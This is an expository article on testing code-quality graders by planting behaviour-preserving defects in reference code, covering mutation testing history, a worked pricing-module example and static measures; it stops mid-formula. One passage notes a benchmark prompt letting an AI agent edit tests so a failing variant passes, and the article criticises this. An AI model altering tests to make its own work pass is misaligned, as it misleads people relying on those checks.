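# Testing Automated Code-Quality Graders with Deliberately Degraded Code

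## Why does a code-quality grader need a test of its own?

A code-quality grader is an automatic procedure that scores how well a program is written, not whether it works. It may be a formula, a static analyser (a tool that inspects code without running it), a language model or a checklist. Developers use graders to compare AI coding systems and choose between candidate solutions. One way to check a grader is to take a good program, make it worse on purpose without changing what it does, and see whether the score falls.

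Two versions of some billing code illustrate the kind of difference that a grader is supposed to register. In version A, one function adds the tax:

```python
VAT = 0.20

def with_vat(net):
    return round(net * (1 + VAT), 2)

def invoice_total(items):
    return with_vat(sum(items))

def quote_total(items, discount):
    return with_vat(sum(items) - discount)
```

In version B, each function adds the tax for itself:

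```python
def invoice_total(items):
    return round(sum(items) * 1.2, 2)

def quote_total(items, discount):
    return round((sum(items) - discount) * 1.2, 2)
```

Both versions return the same totals, so they pass the same billing tests. But when the tax rate changes, the maintainer of version A edits one line, while the maintainer of version B has to find every 1.2 in the program and decide whether each one stands for the tax or for something else. That takes a minute with two functions and an afternoon with two hundred, and any copy the maintainer misses becomes a bug.

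The two versions share what software engineers call correctness and differ in what they call maintainability. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) defines maintainability as how easily people can understand, modify and extend code. ISO/IEC 25010, the international standard for software quality, also separates the two properties. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving AI-written code, follows that standard, using tests to measure correctness and treating naming, structure, complexity and documentation as part of maintainability. The two properties can vary almost independently. In one set of C# tasks that Kadam cites, the correlation between correctness and structural quality was 0.075. Tests have also become much less useful for ranking the best AI systems. By September 2026, the leading system solved 97% of SWE-bench Verified, long the standard benchmark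 of repairs to real software projects, and the third-placed system was less than one percentage point behind.

### The kinds of grader

The oldest graders are static measures, which compute a number from the source text. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent routes through a function: one, plus one for each branching decision. The Maintainability Index combines that count with the number of lines and a tally of operators and operands. Linters such as Pylint, and larger analysers such as SonarQube, count violations of a rule book. Some newer formulas measure how a program's complexity is distributed. Sebastian (2026), in *If coding is solved, what now?*, a post for the company Earendil, describes one called erosion, taken from the benchmark SlopCodeBench. Each function $f$ receives a mass,

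$$\mathrm{mass}(f) = CC(f)\sqrt{SLOC(f)},$$

where $CC$ is cyclomatic complexity and $SLOC$ the number of source lines. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10. It averaged 0.31 in a set of established code repositories and 0.68 in code that AI agents wrote for the benchmark.

Other graders need a reference solution to compare with. CodeBLEU, for example, combines a measure of overlapping word sequences, borrowed from machine translation, with a comparison of the two programs' structure. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, object that such scores capture only surface resemblance. A good solution loses points if it takes a different approach from the reference.

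A language-model grader is a language model prompted to score a program or to choose the better of two. It needs neither a reference solution nor tests, and it can in principle comment on things nobody has written a formula for, such as whether a name is misleading. Sebastian compares a model's scores out of ten to the output of a random number generator, though he admits to exaggerating and says that larger models do better.

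Rubrics break the judgement of code quality into stated criteria, which a person or a model applies. The benchmark FrontierCode includes a code-quality rubric alongside its functional requirements. Wang and colleagues score programs from 0 to 5 by how much work they still need before release. A program that scores 5 needs none. A 4 works perfectly but needs small quality improvements, and a 3 works perfectly but needs major restructuring. A 2 needs small functional repairs, a 1 needs large ones, and a 0 would be quicker to rewrite.

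### Why graders are hard to check

A researcher can check a verdict on correctness by running the program and looking at its output. Maintainability can't be checked this way because it affects how long later changes take, and nobody has asked for those changes yet when the grader gives its score. The researcher could wait and record the hours spent on each change, but those hours also depend on who makes the change and what it is.

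Checking one grader against another also does little to show which is accurate. In one experiment that Kadam reviews, the Maintainability Index and cyclomatic complexity moved in opposite directions on the same programs, so it was unclear which to believe. A comparison of 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-written functions found that complexity measures carried little information once the researchers controlled for size. Practitioners in *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (2025) doubted that existing maintainability metrics reflect maintenance effort at all. *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (2026) relies on three static measures as reproducible signals but warns against substituting them for professional evaluation.

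That leaves human judgement, which Kadam calls the reference for readability, though an expensive one. An expert has to work out what the code does before judging how well it does it, and experts disagree. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the rating scales. On a five-point scale with labels like "slightly helpful", each rater decides what the label means, and the average rating then serves as ground truth. Language-model graders have matched human ratings poorly when researchers have compared them. In one dataset, the correlation for readability was 0.25 on Java code and 0.02 on Python. But a low correlation can result from a bad grader or from unreliable ratings, and the correlation alone isn't enough to distinguish between them.

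### The seeded-defect test

Even without an absolute measure of code quality, an experimenter can test whether a grader recognizes that one program is worse than another. The experimenter knows which is worse because they degraded it deliberately. The test has four steps.

1. Take a reference implementation, meaning an accepted solution that comes with tests.
2. Put one or more seeded defects into a copy of it. A seeded defect is a flaw whose kind and place the experimenter knows, and the altered copy is a degraded variant.
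3. Run the tests on the variant and discard it if any test fails, so that only behaviour-preserving changes remain.
4. Have the grader score the reference and the variant, and compare the scores.

Wang and colleagues built much of a benchmark of 1,962 programs on this pattern. Of their 45 rewriting rules, 19 reduce quality without changing behaviour. Ten of these harm readability, for instance by replacing descriptive names with single letters. The other nine harm design, for instance by deepening nested conditions or by copying a helper function's body into every place that calls it, which is how version A above becomes version B. A language model applies the rules, and unit tests confirm that the variant still works. The tests cannot confirm that the code is worse, or by how much, so a human annotator checks the quality label. This is easier than rating a program from scratch, because the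 annotator no longer has to establish whether it works.

Let $g$ be a grader whose higher scores mean better code, $p$ the reference program and $p'$ a variant that behaves the same but has lower quality. If $g(p') \geq g(p)$, the grader misses that defect, at least in that program and at that severity, which refutes the claim that its score falls whenever quality falls. If $g(p') < g(p)$, the grader is sensitive to that defect, but this is only one instance in favour of the claim. The grader may still miss every other kind of defect, and the result doesn't show whether its scores rank unrelated programs correctly.

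Three simple graders score the billing code differently. Neither version contains a branch, so every function has a cyclomatic complexity of 1, and a grader that averages complexity over functions gives both versions the same score. A grader that penalises length scores version B higher, because it has four lines of code rather than seven, and so rewards the defect. A linter with a rule against unexplained numbers correctly marks version B down, but it could easily miss a global variable that a dozen functions modify, because its rule concerns only numbers.

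Both conditions on $p'$ matter. If the seeded change was harmless, a grader that ignores it has made no mistake. For example, a reviewer might reasonably prefer version B in a program that will never have more than two functions. If the change broke something that the tests do not cover, the grader may have lowered the score because of the bug. Even when both conditions are met, we cannot tell from a lower score alone what caused it. A grader that measures similarity to the reference will usually take points off for any edit, good or bad.

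### Error seeding and mutation testing

Planting faults to measure how well a person or tool finds them is more than fifty years old. Gerald Weinberg described it in 1970 as a way to train and assess programmers, borrowed from the SAGE air-defence system, where it kept radar operators alert. Harlan Mills of IBM turned it into a statistical method in the early 1970s. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a January 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits Mills with suggesting the method and explains it by analogy with a wildlife census, in which biologists release marked animals and count how many turn up in a later catch.

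Suppose a program contains 80 natural bugs and an experimenter plants 20 more. A tester who cannot tell them apart finds 25 bugs, 6 of which were planted. The tester has therefore found 30% of the planted bugs. If natural bugs are equally easy to find, the 19 natural bugs found are also about 30% of their total, so the estimated total is about 63. In general, the estimate is $f/r$, where $f$ is the number of natural bugs found and $r$ is the fraction of planted bugs found. Small changes in the number of planted bugs found can change the estimate substantially. If 5 of the 25 bugs had been planted, the estimate would have been exactly 80, and with 4 it would have been 105.

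The estimate assumes that planted and natural errors are "equally easy to find". *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, warns against estimating the trout in a lake by counting chub, a different fish that may be easier to catch. Zhu et al. (1997), in a survey of ways to judge test suites, write that planted errors are generally much easier to find than natural ones, although *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, which used 408 seeded Pascal programs, found that planted errors can be arbitrarily hard to locate. The survey also describes a more modest use of the method, in which the fraction $r$ measures the quality of the testing. A tester who finds few of the planted bugs is testing badly, however many natural bugs there are. Zhu et al. point out that this use extends beyond running programs to any method for finding faults, which would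 include reading the code.

Mutation testing keeps this second use and makes the planting systematic. Richard Lipton had the idea in a student paper of 1971, and DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, set out the principle behind it; Hamlet had arrived at a similar method independently a year earlier. Error seeding puts many faults into one program. Mutation testing produces many copies, called mutants, each with a single small change, such as `<` turned into `<=` or a statement deleted. The test suite then runs on every copy. If some test gives a different result on the mutant than on the original, the suite has "killed" the mutant. The suite's score is

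$$\frac{D}{M - E},$$

where $M$ is the number of mutants, $D$ the number killed, and $E$ the number of equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original on every input, so that no test can kill them.

*Fault-Based Testing* uses the example of a program that converts line endings between operating systems. A suite of seven tests killed one of four sample mutants. One of the survivors was equivalent to the original program, so it was not counted, and the score was one in three. An eighth test, a file with mixed line endings, killed another mutant. It should have killed the last one too, but that mutant gave the same output as the original program, which was itself wrong on that file. One of the chapter's authors had been using the program regularly and believed it was correct.

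The inventors linked such tiny changes to serious bugs by assuming that competent programmers write programs that are close to correct, and that tests that catch simple errors also catch most complex ones. DeMillo and colleagues named the second assumption the coupling effect. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) proved a version of it for decision tables, a very restricted kind of program. They showed that test data that distinguishes a table from all mutants that differ from it in one entry also distinguishes it from every other table with the same conditions and actions. The proof requires each rule in the table to have a distinct set of actions, and they give a pair of tables for which the conclusion fails without that requirement.

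### What changes when the subject is a grader

Mutation testing evaluates a test suite by making small changes to a program, called mutants, and checking that the tests fail when behaviour changes. A good quality grader has to respond to changes that leave every test passing, so the only useful mutants for testing it are equivalent mutants, which preserve behaviour and which mutation testers treat as a nuisance and subtract from their total. The test suite is used here to decide which variants enter the experiment.

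No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so in practice "behaviour-preserving" means that the variant passed the available tests. Those tests can miss bugs. Kadam reports that when the EvalPlus project expanded the tests for HumanEval, a popular set of short programming problems, by a factor of 80, pass rates fell by up to 28.9%. A weak suite would let some broken variants into a seeded-defect test, and the grader would be credited with recognising poor design when it had found a bug.

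The coupling effect does not carry over to graders either. A test suite built to catch small faults may also catch large ones, because a test that executes a faulty line can fail whatever the reason for the fault. A linter responds only to the patterns in its rules. A language model has no such list, but catching bad variable names is no reason to expect it to catch a hidden structural change, meaning one that worsens the design but is hard to see in any single line. Adding new shared state is one example.

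Even when a change leaves a program's behavior the same, someone still has to judge whether it made the code worse. The original line-ending program stops with an error when the position in a buffer is greater than or equal to a limit, and its equivalent mutant stops only when the position equals the limit. The two behave identically because the position advances one step at a time and can't skip the limit. A mutation tester would therefore discard the mutant as worthless. A careful reviewer would object to it because if a later programmer changes the loop to advance three steps at a time, the position will jump from 996 to 999, past the limit of 998, and on a long enough line the program will write beyond the end of the buffer.

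## How can a reference implementation be made worse without breaking it?

The following Python module prices an order for an online shop. Amounts are in whole cents, and `lines` is a list of (price, quantity) pairs.

```python
TAX_RATE = 10               # per cent
MEMBER_RATE = 5             # per cent
FREE_SHIPPING_FROM = 5000
SHIPPING_FEE = 500

def percent_of(amount, rate):
    return round(amount * rate / 100)

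def subtotal(lines):
    return sum(price * quantity for price, quantity in lines)

def discount(amount, is_member):
    return percent_of(amount, MEMBER_RATE) if is_member else 0

def shipping(amount):
    return 0 if amount >= FREE_SHIPPING_FROM else SHIPPING_FEE

def order_total(lines, is_member):
    goods = subtotal(lines)
    goods -= discount(goods, is_member)
    net = goods + shipping(goods)
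    return net + percent_of(net, TAX_RATE)
```

Two orders serve as its tests. A member who buys two items at 3,000 cents each gets 300 off, pays no shipping and owes 570 in tax, for a total of 6,270 cents. A non-member who buys one item at 1,000 cents pays 500 for shipping and 150 in tax, for a total of 1,650 cents.

The module is easy to change because the rounding rule for percentages is defined in one place, each name has one meaning, and every function receives what it needs through its arguments. An experimenter can degrade any of these properties without changing either total.

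### A duplicated function

The simplest defect is a copy of a helper function under a new name, with callers split between the original and the copy. For example, `discount` still calls `percent_of`, while `order_total` now calls the copy.

```python
# before
def order_total(lines, is_member):
    ...
    return net + percent_of(net, TAX_RATE)

# after
def tax_on(base, rate):
    return round(base * rate / 100)

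def order_total(lines, is_member):
    ...
    return net + tax_on(net, TAX_RATE)
```

The harm appears at the next correction. Python's `round` sends an exact half to the nearest even number, so a 5% discount on 5,010 cents comes to 250 and not 251. Suppose that a member complains and the shop decides that halves should go up. The maintainer finds `percent_of` and corrects it:

```python
def percent_of(amount, rate):
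    return (amount * rate + 50) // 100
```

In the reference implementation, this one edit corrects both the discount and the tax. In the degraded variant, the tax keeps the old rounding, so a non-member who orders 5,005 cents of goods pays 500 cents in tax instead of 501. Both tests still pass because neither test uses an order that involves half a cent.

Researchers call a repeated piece of code a clone and sort clones into four types. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) calls them exact, renamed, near-miss (edited) and semantic (same behaviour).

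| Type | What may differ from the original | A copy of `percent_of` |
|---|---|---|
| 1, exact | Whitespace, comments and layout | The same function pasted into another file |
| 2, renamed | Also names, types and literal values | `tax_on` as above |
| 3, edited | Also some added, removed or changed statements | `tax_on` with an opening check that returns 0 when the rate is 0 |
| 4, same-behaviour | Everything except what the code does | `tax_on` rewritten with whole-number division |

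The type 4 copy might look like this:

```python
def tax_on(base, rate):
    whole, rest = divmod(base * rate, 100)
    if rest > 50 or (rest == 50 and whole % 2):
        whole += 1
    return whole
```

It returns the same result as `percent_of` for any ordinary amount, including rounding halves to even numbers, but the two functions share almost no text. Traditional clone detectors do well on the first three types and struggle with the fourth, according to *Evaluating Small-Scale Code Models for Code Clone Detection* (2025). A maintainer has the same difficulty, because searching the module for `round(` finds a renamed clone but not this one. The experimenter can therefore choose the clone type to vary how well a defect is hidden without changing its basic nature.

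Duplication is also a realistic flaw to plant. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents extend their own programs step by step and measured the share of lines that either repeat other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. That share was 2.3 times as high in the agents' code as in 473 open-source Python repositories. The measure combines duplication with other wasteful code, so it doesn't show how much of the excess was duplication.

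### A redefined function

Python gives no warning when a module defines the same function name twice. The Python documentation's *Function definitions* describes a `def` as an executable statement that binds the function's name to a function object, so a later `def` with the same name rebinds it to a new object.

```python
# before
def shipping(amount):
    return 0 if amount >= FREE_SHIPPING_FROM else SHIPPING_FEE

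# after
def shipping(amount):
    return 0 if amount >= FREE_SHIPPING_FROM else SHIPPING_FEE

# ... two hundred lines later ...

def shipping(amount):
    return 0 if amount >= FREE_SHIPPING_FROM else SHIPPING_FEE
```

`order_total` looks up the name each time it runs, so once the module has loaded it always calls the later definition. If the two bodies are identical, the earlier one is dead code (code that never runs). It does no harm until a maintainer edits it, sees no effect and wastes time finding out why.

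Duplicate definitions with different bodies are riskier for the experiment. Suppose one uses `>` where the reference has `>=`, and so charges shipping on an order of exactly 5,000 cents. If that definition comes first, the module behaves as before but contains a dead function with the wrong shipping rule. If it comes second, customers with an order of exactly 5,000 cents pay 500 cents too much before tax. The two test orders pass either way because neither contains goods worth 5,000 cents. An experimenter who wants a design defect rather than a bug has to put the altered definition first.

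Even then, the earlier definition may not be dead. Functions in Python are objects, and a program can store one under another name before the second `def` runs:

```python
def shipping(amount):
    ...                                 # earlier definition

CARRIERS = {"standard": shipping}

def shipping(amount):
    ...                                 # later definition
```

`CARRIERS["standard"]` still refers to the earlier `shipping` function, while a plain call to `shipping` runs the later one. Default argument values can also preserve a reference to the earlier function, because Python evaluates them once, when it executes the definition (Python documentation, *Compound statements*). So can decorators, which are wrappers that Python applies to a function when defining it, because some libraries use them to register functions. The experimenter has to search for such references before treating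 the earlier body as dead.

The linter Ruff has a rule that flags a name the code redefines before using it. Astral's *redefined-while-unused (F811)* describes such redefinitions as "often indicative of a mistake". The rule doesn't flag this module, because the line that fills `CARRIERS` uses `shipping` before the code redefines it. But having two versions of `shipping` in use is more dangerous than having one in use and one unused.

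A Java class can't contain the direct equivalent, because Oracle's *Classes*, a chapter of the Java language specification, makes it a compile-time error for one class to declare two methods with the same name and parameter types. Java does allow methods that share a name but differ in their parameter types, and the compiler chooses between them by the types of the arguments. An experimenter could plant `shipping(long amount)` next to `shipping(int amount)`, but both methods would remain callable, so the result is closer to a clone than to a redefinition. Defects seeded in Python therefore don't all have direct Java equivalents, which matters when comparing a grader's results across languages.

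### A hidden structural change

A reader can spot a copy or a redefinition by finding both places in the code, but some defects have no second place to compare. In the next variant, `discount` reads the customer's membership from a module-level dictionary instead of receiving it as an argument.

```python
# before
def discount(amount, is_member):
    return percent_of(amount, MEMBER_RATE) if is_member else 0

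def order_total(lines, is_member):
    goods = subtotal(lines)
    goods -= discount(goods, is_member)
    ...

# after
_customer = {"is_member": False}

def discount(amount):
    return percent_of(amount, MEMBER_RATE) if _customer["is_member"] else 0

def order_total(lines, is_member):
    _customer["is_member"] = is_member
    goods = subtotal(lines)
    goods -= discount(goods)
    ...
```

`order_total` still takes the same arguments and returns the same totals, but `discount` now depends on which order the program priced last. If a developer later adds a basket page that calls `discount(6000)` to preview a saving, the page will show a member's discount to anyone who arrives just after a member has checked out. On a server that prices two orders at once, one order can overwrite the membership value that the other has set but not yet read. Every line of the variant is ordinary Python,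 and the defect is a dependency between functions that their signatures no longer show.

*SmellBench* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) plants code smells, which are recurring signs of poor design, in well-known Python projects and tests AI agents on removing them. In one variant of Click, a library for command-line programs, a single added line stores the parser's internal state as an attribute, which another class reads. The attribute is valid only after parsing has finished, but nothing in the code enforces that order.

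A different structural change merges the helpers into their caller:

```python
def order_total(lines, is_member):
    goods = 0
    for price, quantity in lines:
        goods += price * quantity
    if is_member:
        goods -= round(goods * MEMBER_RATE / 100)
    net = goods
    if goods < FREE_SHIPPING_FROM:
        net += SHIPPING_FEE
    return net + round(net * TAX_RATE / 100)
```

This version is nine lines long under its heading, and some programmers would rather read it than five separate functions. Merging does more harm when the resulting function is long. In one program collected by Orlanski and colleagues, an agent had added each new feature of a code-search tool to the same function until it was 117 lines long, with branches for every kind of rule and every source of matches inside one loop. An experimenter who wants a merged function that is clearly worse needs a reference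 implementation with enough code to merge.

### Seeding by hand, by rule and by language model

A programmer who plants defects by hand can put each one where it will do the most harm and write it as a hurried colleague would. This gives close control, but making many variants takes a long time. An average case in *SmellBench* changes 232.5 lines across 3.8 files, which would take a person a good part of a working day to do carefully. One person's variants also tend to share that person's habits.

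Degrading code with fixed rules takes less effort. A program parses the source into a syntax tree, in which each loop, condition and name is a separate node, then changes the tree and writes it back out as code. The experimenter knows exactly what the rule changed and can apply it to thousands of programs. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (Haroon, Khan and Gulzar, 2026) used fixed edits to make 22,374 variants of Java and Python programs. It studied tests written by language models, not code-quality graders. Its behaviour-preserving edits include adding empty loops, empty `else` blocks, unused parameters and misleading variable names.

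Many of these edits are ones that even a careless programmer would have no reason to make. A grader that marks down a loop such as `for i in range(1): pass` has recognised perhaps little more than that the code is odd. The edits can also change what the code does. In Python that loop sets `i` to 0, which can break a function that already uses `i`. One of the listed renamings changes `count` to `sum`, and a module-level variable called `sum` would break `subtotal` in the pricing module, because `subtotal` needs Python's built-in function of that name. OpenSSF's *Avoid reusing names of variables, functions, classes, built-in functions, packages*, a guide from a foundation for open-source security, warns about this sort of collision and adds that global names make the problem worse.

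Simple rules work best for introducing defects that consist of one visible property. Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, made two degraded variants of each of 230 Java files. In one they removed every comment, and in the other they made the names and comments meaningless but kept the structure. A response to the first variant can be attributed to the missing comments, but a response to the second could be due to the names or the comments, since both changed.

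Language models can introduce defects that would be hard to write as a rule, such as giving a class a responsibility that belongs in another. Wang and colleagues give a model one written instruction at a time. The model first checks whether the instruction applies to the program (inlining a helper, for example, requires a program that has one) and then rewrites the code. Lin and colleagues leave more to the model. Their agent searches files of more than 500 lines for five places where a given smell would fit naturally, with at most two in any one file, and then injects the smell at a chosen place. This procedure produced 294 cases, 42 in each of seven projects, and used about two million tokens per case.

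Using a model to degrade code makes the changes more realistic, but the experimenter loses some control over them. A model asked to duplicate a helper may also tidy a neighbouring loop, reword a comment or correct something it takes for a mistake. It may also break the code. When Peitek and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 only to make code more readable, its rewrites occasionally changed what the code did. A model's changes can also be too similar. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their injections resemble one another from case to case, and a grader could come to respond to that resemblance. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing one of four models at random for each step, although two of them, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, later graded the same programs.

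Two alternatives don't require planting flaws. An experimenter can reverse a real refactoring by using the older version from a project's history as the degraded one. This is very realistic, but as Lin and colleagues point out, developers usually mix refactoring with new features and bug fixes in the same commits, so the two versions rarely behave the same. The experimenter can also ask a weaker model to write the solution from scratch, which is one of the methods in *Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts* (2025). The resulting code looks natural and is presumably of lower quality, but there is no record of which flaws it contains or where.

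A rule-based edit is usually enough to introduce a clone or a redefinition, provided that it checks for name collisions. For shared state or misplaced responsibility, the best compromise between cost and control seems to be for a model to draft the edit and a person to trim it to the one intended change.

### Checking a variant

A variant must pass the same tests as the original implementation. Lin and colleagues send a failing variant back to the agent with the error messages and discard it if it fails again. But their repair prompt allows the agent to "adjust test-related code if needed". A variant that passes only after the agent has edited the tests may no longer behave like the original.

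Test order also matters when code uses shared state. Suppose the model had written an `order_total` that sets `_customer["is_member"]` to true for members and never resets it. Both tests pass if the non-member's order runs first, but if the member's order runs first, the non-member gets a discount of 50 and pays 1,595 instead of 1,650. A single run could miss this bug, so it's worth running the suite several times in random order.

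Passing the tests means little unless they execute the edited code. Lin and colleagues use coverage analysis, which records the lines that run during each test, to find the tests that execute the altered methods. They drop cases with no such test, and the remaining cases average 23 tests each. For dead code, coverage should show that the planted function never ran but the code around it did.

Tests can cover code without catching bugs in it. The pricing module's two tests run both outcomes of `shipping`, free and paid, but still pass when `>=` becomes `>`. For a stronger check, based on mutation testing, the experimenter temporarily plants a few real bugs in the lines that the defect will touch and runs the tests before accepting a variant. If the tests still pass, they can't show that a change to those lines preserves behavior, and the suite needs another test, in this case an order of exactly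 5,000 cents.

A variant should also contain only one defect, or the experimenter won't know which one the grader responded to. The merged `order_total` above removes four helpers, but it also writes out the percentage formula twice, so it contains a clone as well as an overlong function. Keeping `percent_of` as a separate helper and merging only the other three avoids that. Wang and colleagues deliberately apply a random number of instructions in sequence, because real programs have several faults at once. Their variants are suited to testing whether scores track overall quality, but less suited to finding out which kinds of defect a grader misses.

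Each variant needs a severity level, since a grader may detect a severe defect and miss a mild one of the same kind. Lin and colleagues write the level into the prompt. For feature envy, a smell in which a method mostly handles another class's data, an easy case spans two files and reads the other class's data openly. A medium case spans at least three files and passes through intermediate calls. A hard case spans four or more, makes the dependency look intentional and includes at least one false lead. These levels describe how hard the smell is to find and repair, not how much harm it does. The ordering is also rough, since when agents knew only the file and the type of smell, their repairs earned average quality scores of 0.47 on easy cases, 0.50 on medium ones and 0.37 on hard ones. Recording harm and concealment separately would be better for testing graders. For the duplicated helper,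 harm could be the number of copies that a later fix must change, and concealment could be the clone type.

The degraded code must not contain names or comments that reveal its defect. A copy named `percent_of_2`, or a comment saying that a function repeats another one, lets a language-model grader find the flaw by reading English. Removing such comments and choosing plausible names fixes the obvious cases. Layout can also reveal which version was altered if the seeding tool breaks lines or quotes strings differently from the original author, so both versions should go through the same automatic formatter. Neutral variants are needed to test whether a grader is reacting to the defect or only to the fact that the code was edited.

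Someone still has to confirm that the variant is worse. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, a programmer with 14 years' experience checked every program, spending an average of 25 seconds on each, and left the intended score unchanged for 73% of them. Two other experts scored a sample of 196, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 96.7%. These figures cover programs with bugs as well as those with only stylistic or structural faults. More importantly, the material for the check included a comparison with the original program and the instructions the model had followed. An annotator who reads "introduce duplicated code" already knows which version is supposed to be worse. The agreement shows that experts apply the scale consistently when they know what happened to the code, but an expert who didn't know might have judged differently.

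A reviewer gets both versions, unlabelled and in random order, and says which one they would rather maintain and why. The reason matters because a reviewer who prefers the reference for its shorter lines hasn't confirmed that the duplicated helper is a defect. If reviewers prefer the variant, as some would with the nine-line `order_total`, the experiment should exclude it.

It also helps to ask separately whether the defect looks natural. *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), which planted flaws in the instructions for programs rather than in the programs, used a judge from a different model family than the model that planted them. Three researchers then rated 100 examples independently, settled disagreements by majority vote, and found that 97% contained the intended kind of flaw and 86% looked natural.

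### Weak tests and flawed references

All of this assumes sound starting material, which popular benchmarks often don't provide. SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from the history of real software projects and provides a description, a reference solution and hidden tests for each, which is what a seeded-defect test needs. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a 2026 audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, concluded that about 30% are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents then examined these in depth, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinion from the description, tests and reference solution before reading the automatic analysis, and counted 249 broken tasks. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so neither count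 includes any faults that the filter missed.

OpenAI describes four kinds of fault, each of which would damage a seeded-defect test differently. Some tasks have low-coverage tests, which let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%, the largest gap between the two reviews. With tests like these, a variant of the pricing module that wrongly charges shipping at exactly 5,000 cents would be accepted as behaviour-preserving. A grader that reacted to the bug would then get false credit, and a grader that correctly judged the design to be no worse would be marked as having missed a defect.

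*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* describes a similar injustice.

If a wrong function passes its tests and a language model correctly grades it as wrong, the benchmark counts that grade as an error. This 2025 study therefore checked the programming benchmark CoderEval before using it, and kept only 184 of its 230 Java problems and 190 of its 230 Python problems.

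Overly strict tests, which enforce details that the task description never mentions, have the reverse effect and reject variants that still work. The shared-state variant charges every customer the same price as the original, but it fails a test that calls `discount(6000, True)` directly, because its `discount` takes only one argument. The experimenter then discards the variant. Variants with clones, dead code or bad names are more likely to pass such tests than variants with structural changes, so a strict suite biases the experiment towards shallow defects and overrates any grader that detects only those.

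The remaining faults are in the task description, which may omit or contradict a requirement that the tests enforce. In one task, the description specifies a single space at the start of a table-of-contents entry, but the hidden tests require two. A reference solution that passes those tests therefore violates the description. A grader that sees both the description and the solution may justifiably give the reference a low score, which leaves little room for the degraded variant to score lower.

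The audit checked whether tests and descriptions are a fair basis for judging solutions, but an accepted solution can satisfy both and still be badly written. Lin and colleagues concede that the projects they used may already contain oversized classes and other code smells. Adding a fourth copy of a rounding formula makes less difference than adding a second, and merging helpers can improve a program that its author split into too many pieces. The blind reviewer should therefore assess the reference before anyone degrades it.

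Bugs in the reference also cause trouble, especially if someone created the tests by recording its output. Suppose the shop's written rules had always required rounding halves up. `percent_of` would have been wrong from the start, and a recorded test would expect a discount of 250 on 5,010 cents. A language model that merged the helpers and happened to round correctly would fail that test, while every variant that preserved the bug would pass. To avoid this, the experimenter has to take the expected results from the shop's rules, not from the program.

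## Which seeded defects do static measures register?

Formulas that a tool computes from the source text are the easiest graders to test because they always give the same text the same score. If a degraded variant scores differently from its reference implementation, the edit caused the difference. However, some common defects improve the score instead of lowering it.

### Lines of code and cyclomatic complexity

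The simplest measure counts lines, usually excluding blank lines and comments. The pricing module from the previous section has 17 lines. Copying `percent_of` under a new name adds two, and so does redefining `shipping` or moving the customer's membership into a shared dictionary. A grader that penalises length marks all three variants down equally, even though the shared dictionary can give one customer another customer's discount, while an unused definition mostly wastes a maintainer's time. Merging the helpers into `order_total` shortens the module to 14 lines, which the same grader scores as an improvement.

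The shared dictionary raises the line count only because creating it takes one line and filling it takes another. In Lin and colleagues' Click variant, the single new line that exposes the parser's state to another class barely changes the count in a library of several thousand lines.

Cyclomatic complexity (CC), which is one plus the number of branching decisions in a function, responds to different defects. The copy of `percent_of` contains no branch, so it doesn't change the highest complexity in the module. Merging the helpers raises the complexity of `order_total` from 1 to 4, which is still low. The upper bound for an unproblematic function in Radon, a widely used Python analysis tool, is about 10, so a grader that reports only functions above that bound would flag none of these variants.

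Sebastian, whose job at Earendil was to find a way to measure sloppy code, found the change in the number of lines "surprisingly effective", though he expects it to stop working once people optimise for it. He starts from the common experience that when an AI system writes nearly all of a project, adding one feature can produce a huge number of new lines, and people can't keep up with a program that grows by millions of lines a month.

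The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Lines of code are useful* argues that every line added to a program raises its maintenance costs from then on. If a team spends a quarter of its time on maintenance and the program doubles in size, maintenance will take half its time. That leaves half for new work instead of three quarters, so new development slows by a third.

In ordinary use, the problem with this argument is that a program may be long because it does a lot. A seeded-defect test removes that problem because the reference and the variant do the same thing, so the program would work without any extra line. Such a line may still be worth having, like the one that names the tax rate in the billing code.

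### Verbosity and erosion

Orlanski and colleagues needed measures for programs that are repeatedly extended. Their benchmark, SlopCodeBench, now has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, an AI agent receives a new specification and extends the code it left at the previous one, with no record of the earlier conversation. The specification defines only what the program accepts and returns, not its functions or classes, and the tests stay hidden. The agent therefore chooses the design itself and must build on it at later checkpoints.

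In one problem, an agent builds a code-search tool. At the first checkpoint, the tool only has to search Python files for exact text and regular expressions. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then patterns that match the structure of code, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that hardcodes the `.py` file ending can pass every test at the first checkpoint, but it has to restructure its file search at the second.

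The benchmark's verbosity score is the share of lines that are wasteful or repeated:

$$\mathrm{Verbosity} = \frac{|\text{flagged lines} \cup \text{clone lines}|}{\mathrm{LOC}}.$$

A line is flagged if it matches a rule for detecting wasteful code. One rule listed on *SlopCode Bench*, Snorkel AI's public leaderboard for the benchmark, matches loops over `range(len(seq))`, where Python's `enumerate` would be tidier. Another matches a hand-written minimum or maximum. The formula takes the union of flagged and cloned lines, so a line that is both counts once.

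For erosion, let $H$ be the combined mass of the functions with a complexity above 10 and $T$ the mass of the whole program, where a function's mass is again $CC\sqrt{SLOC}$. Then

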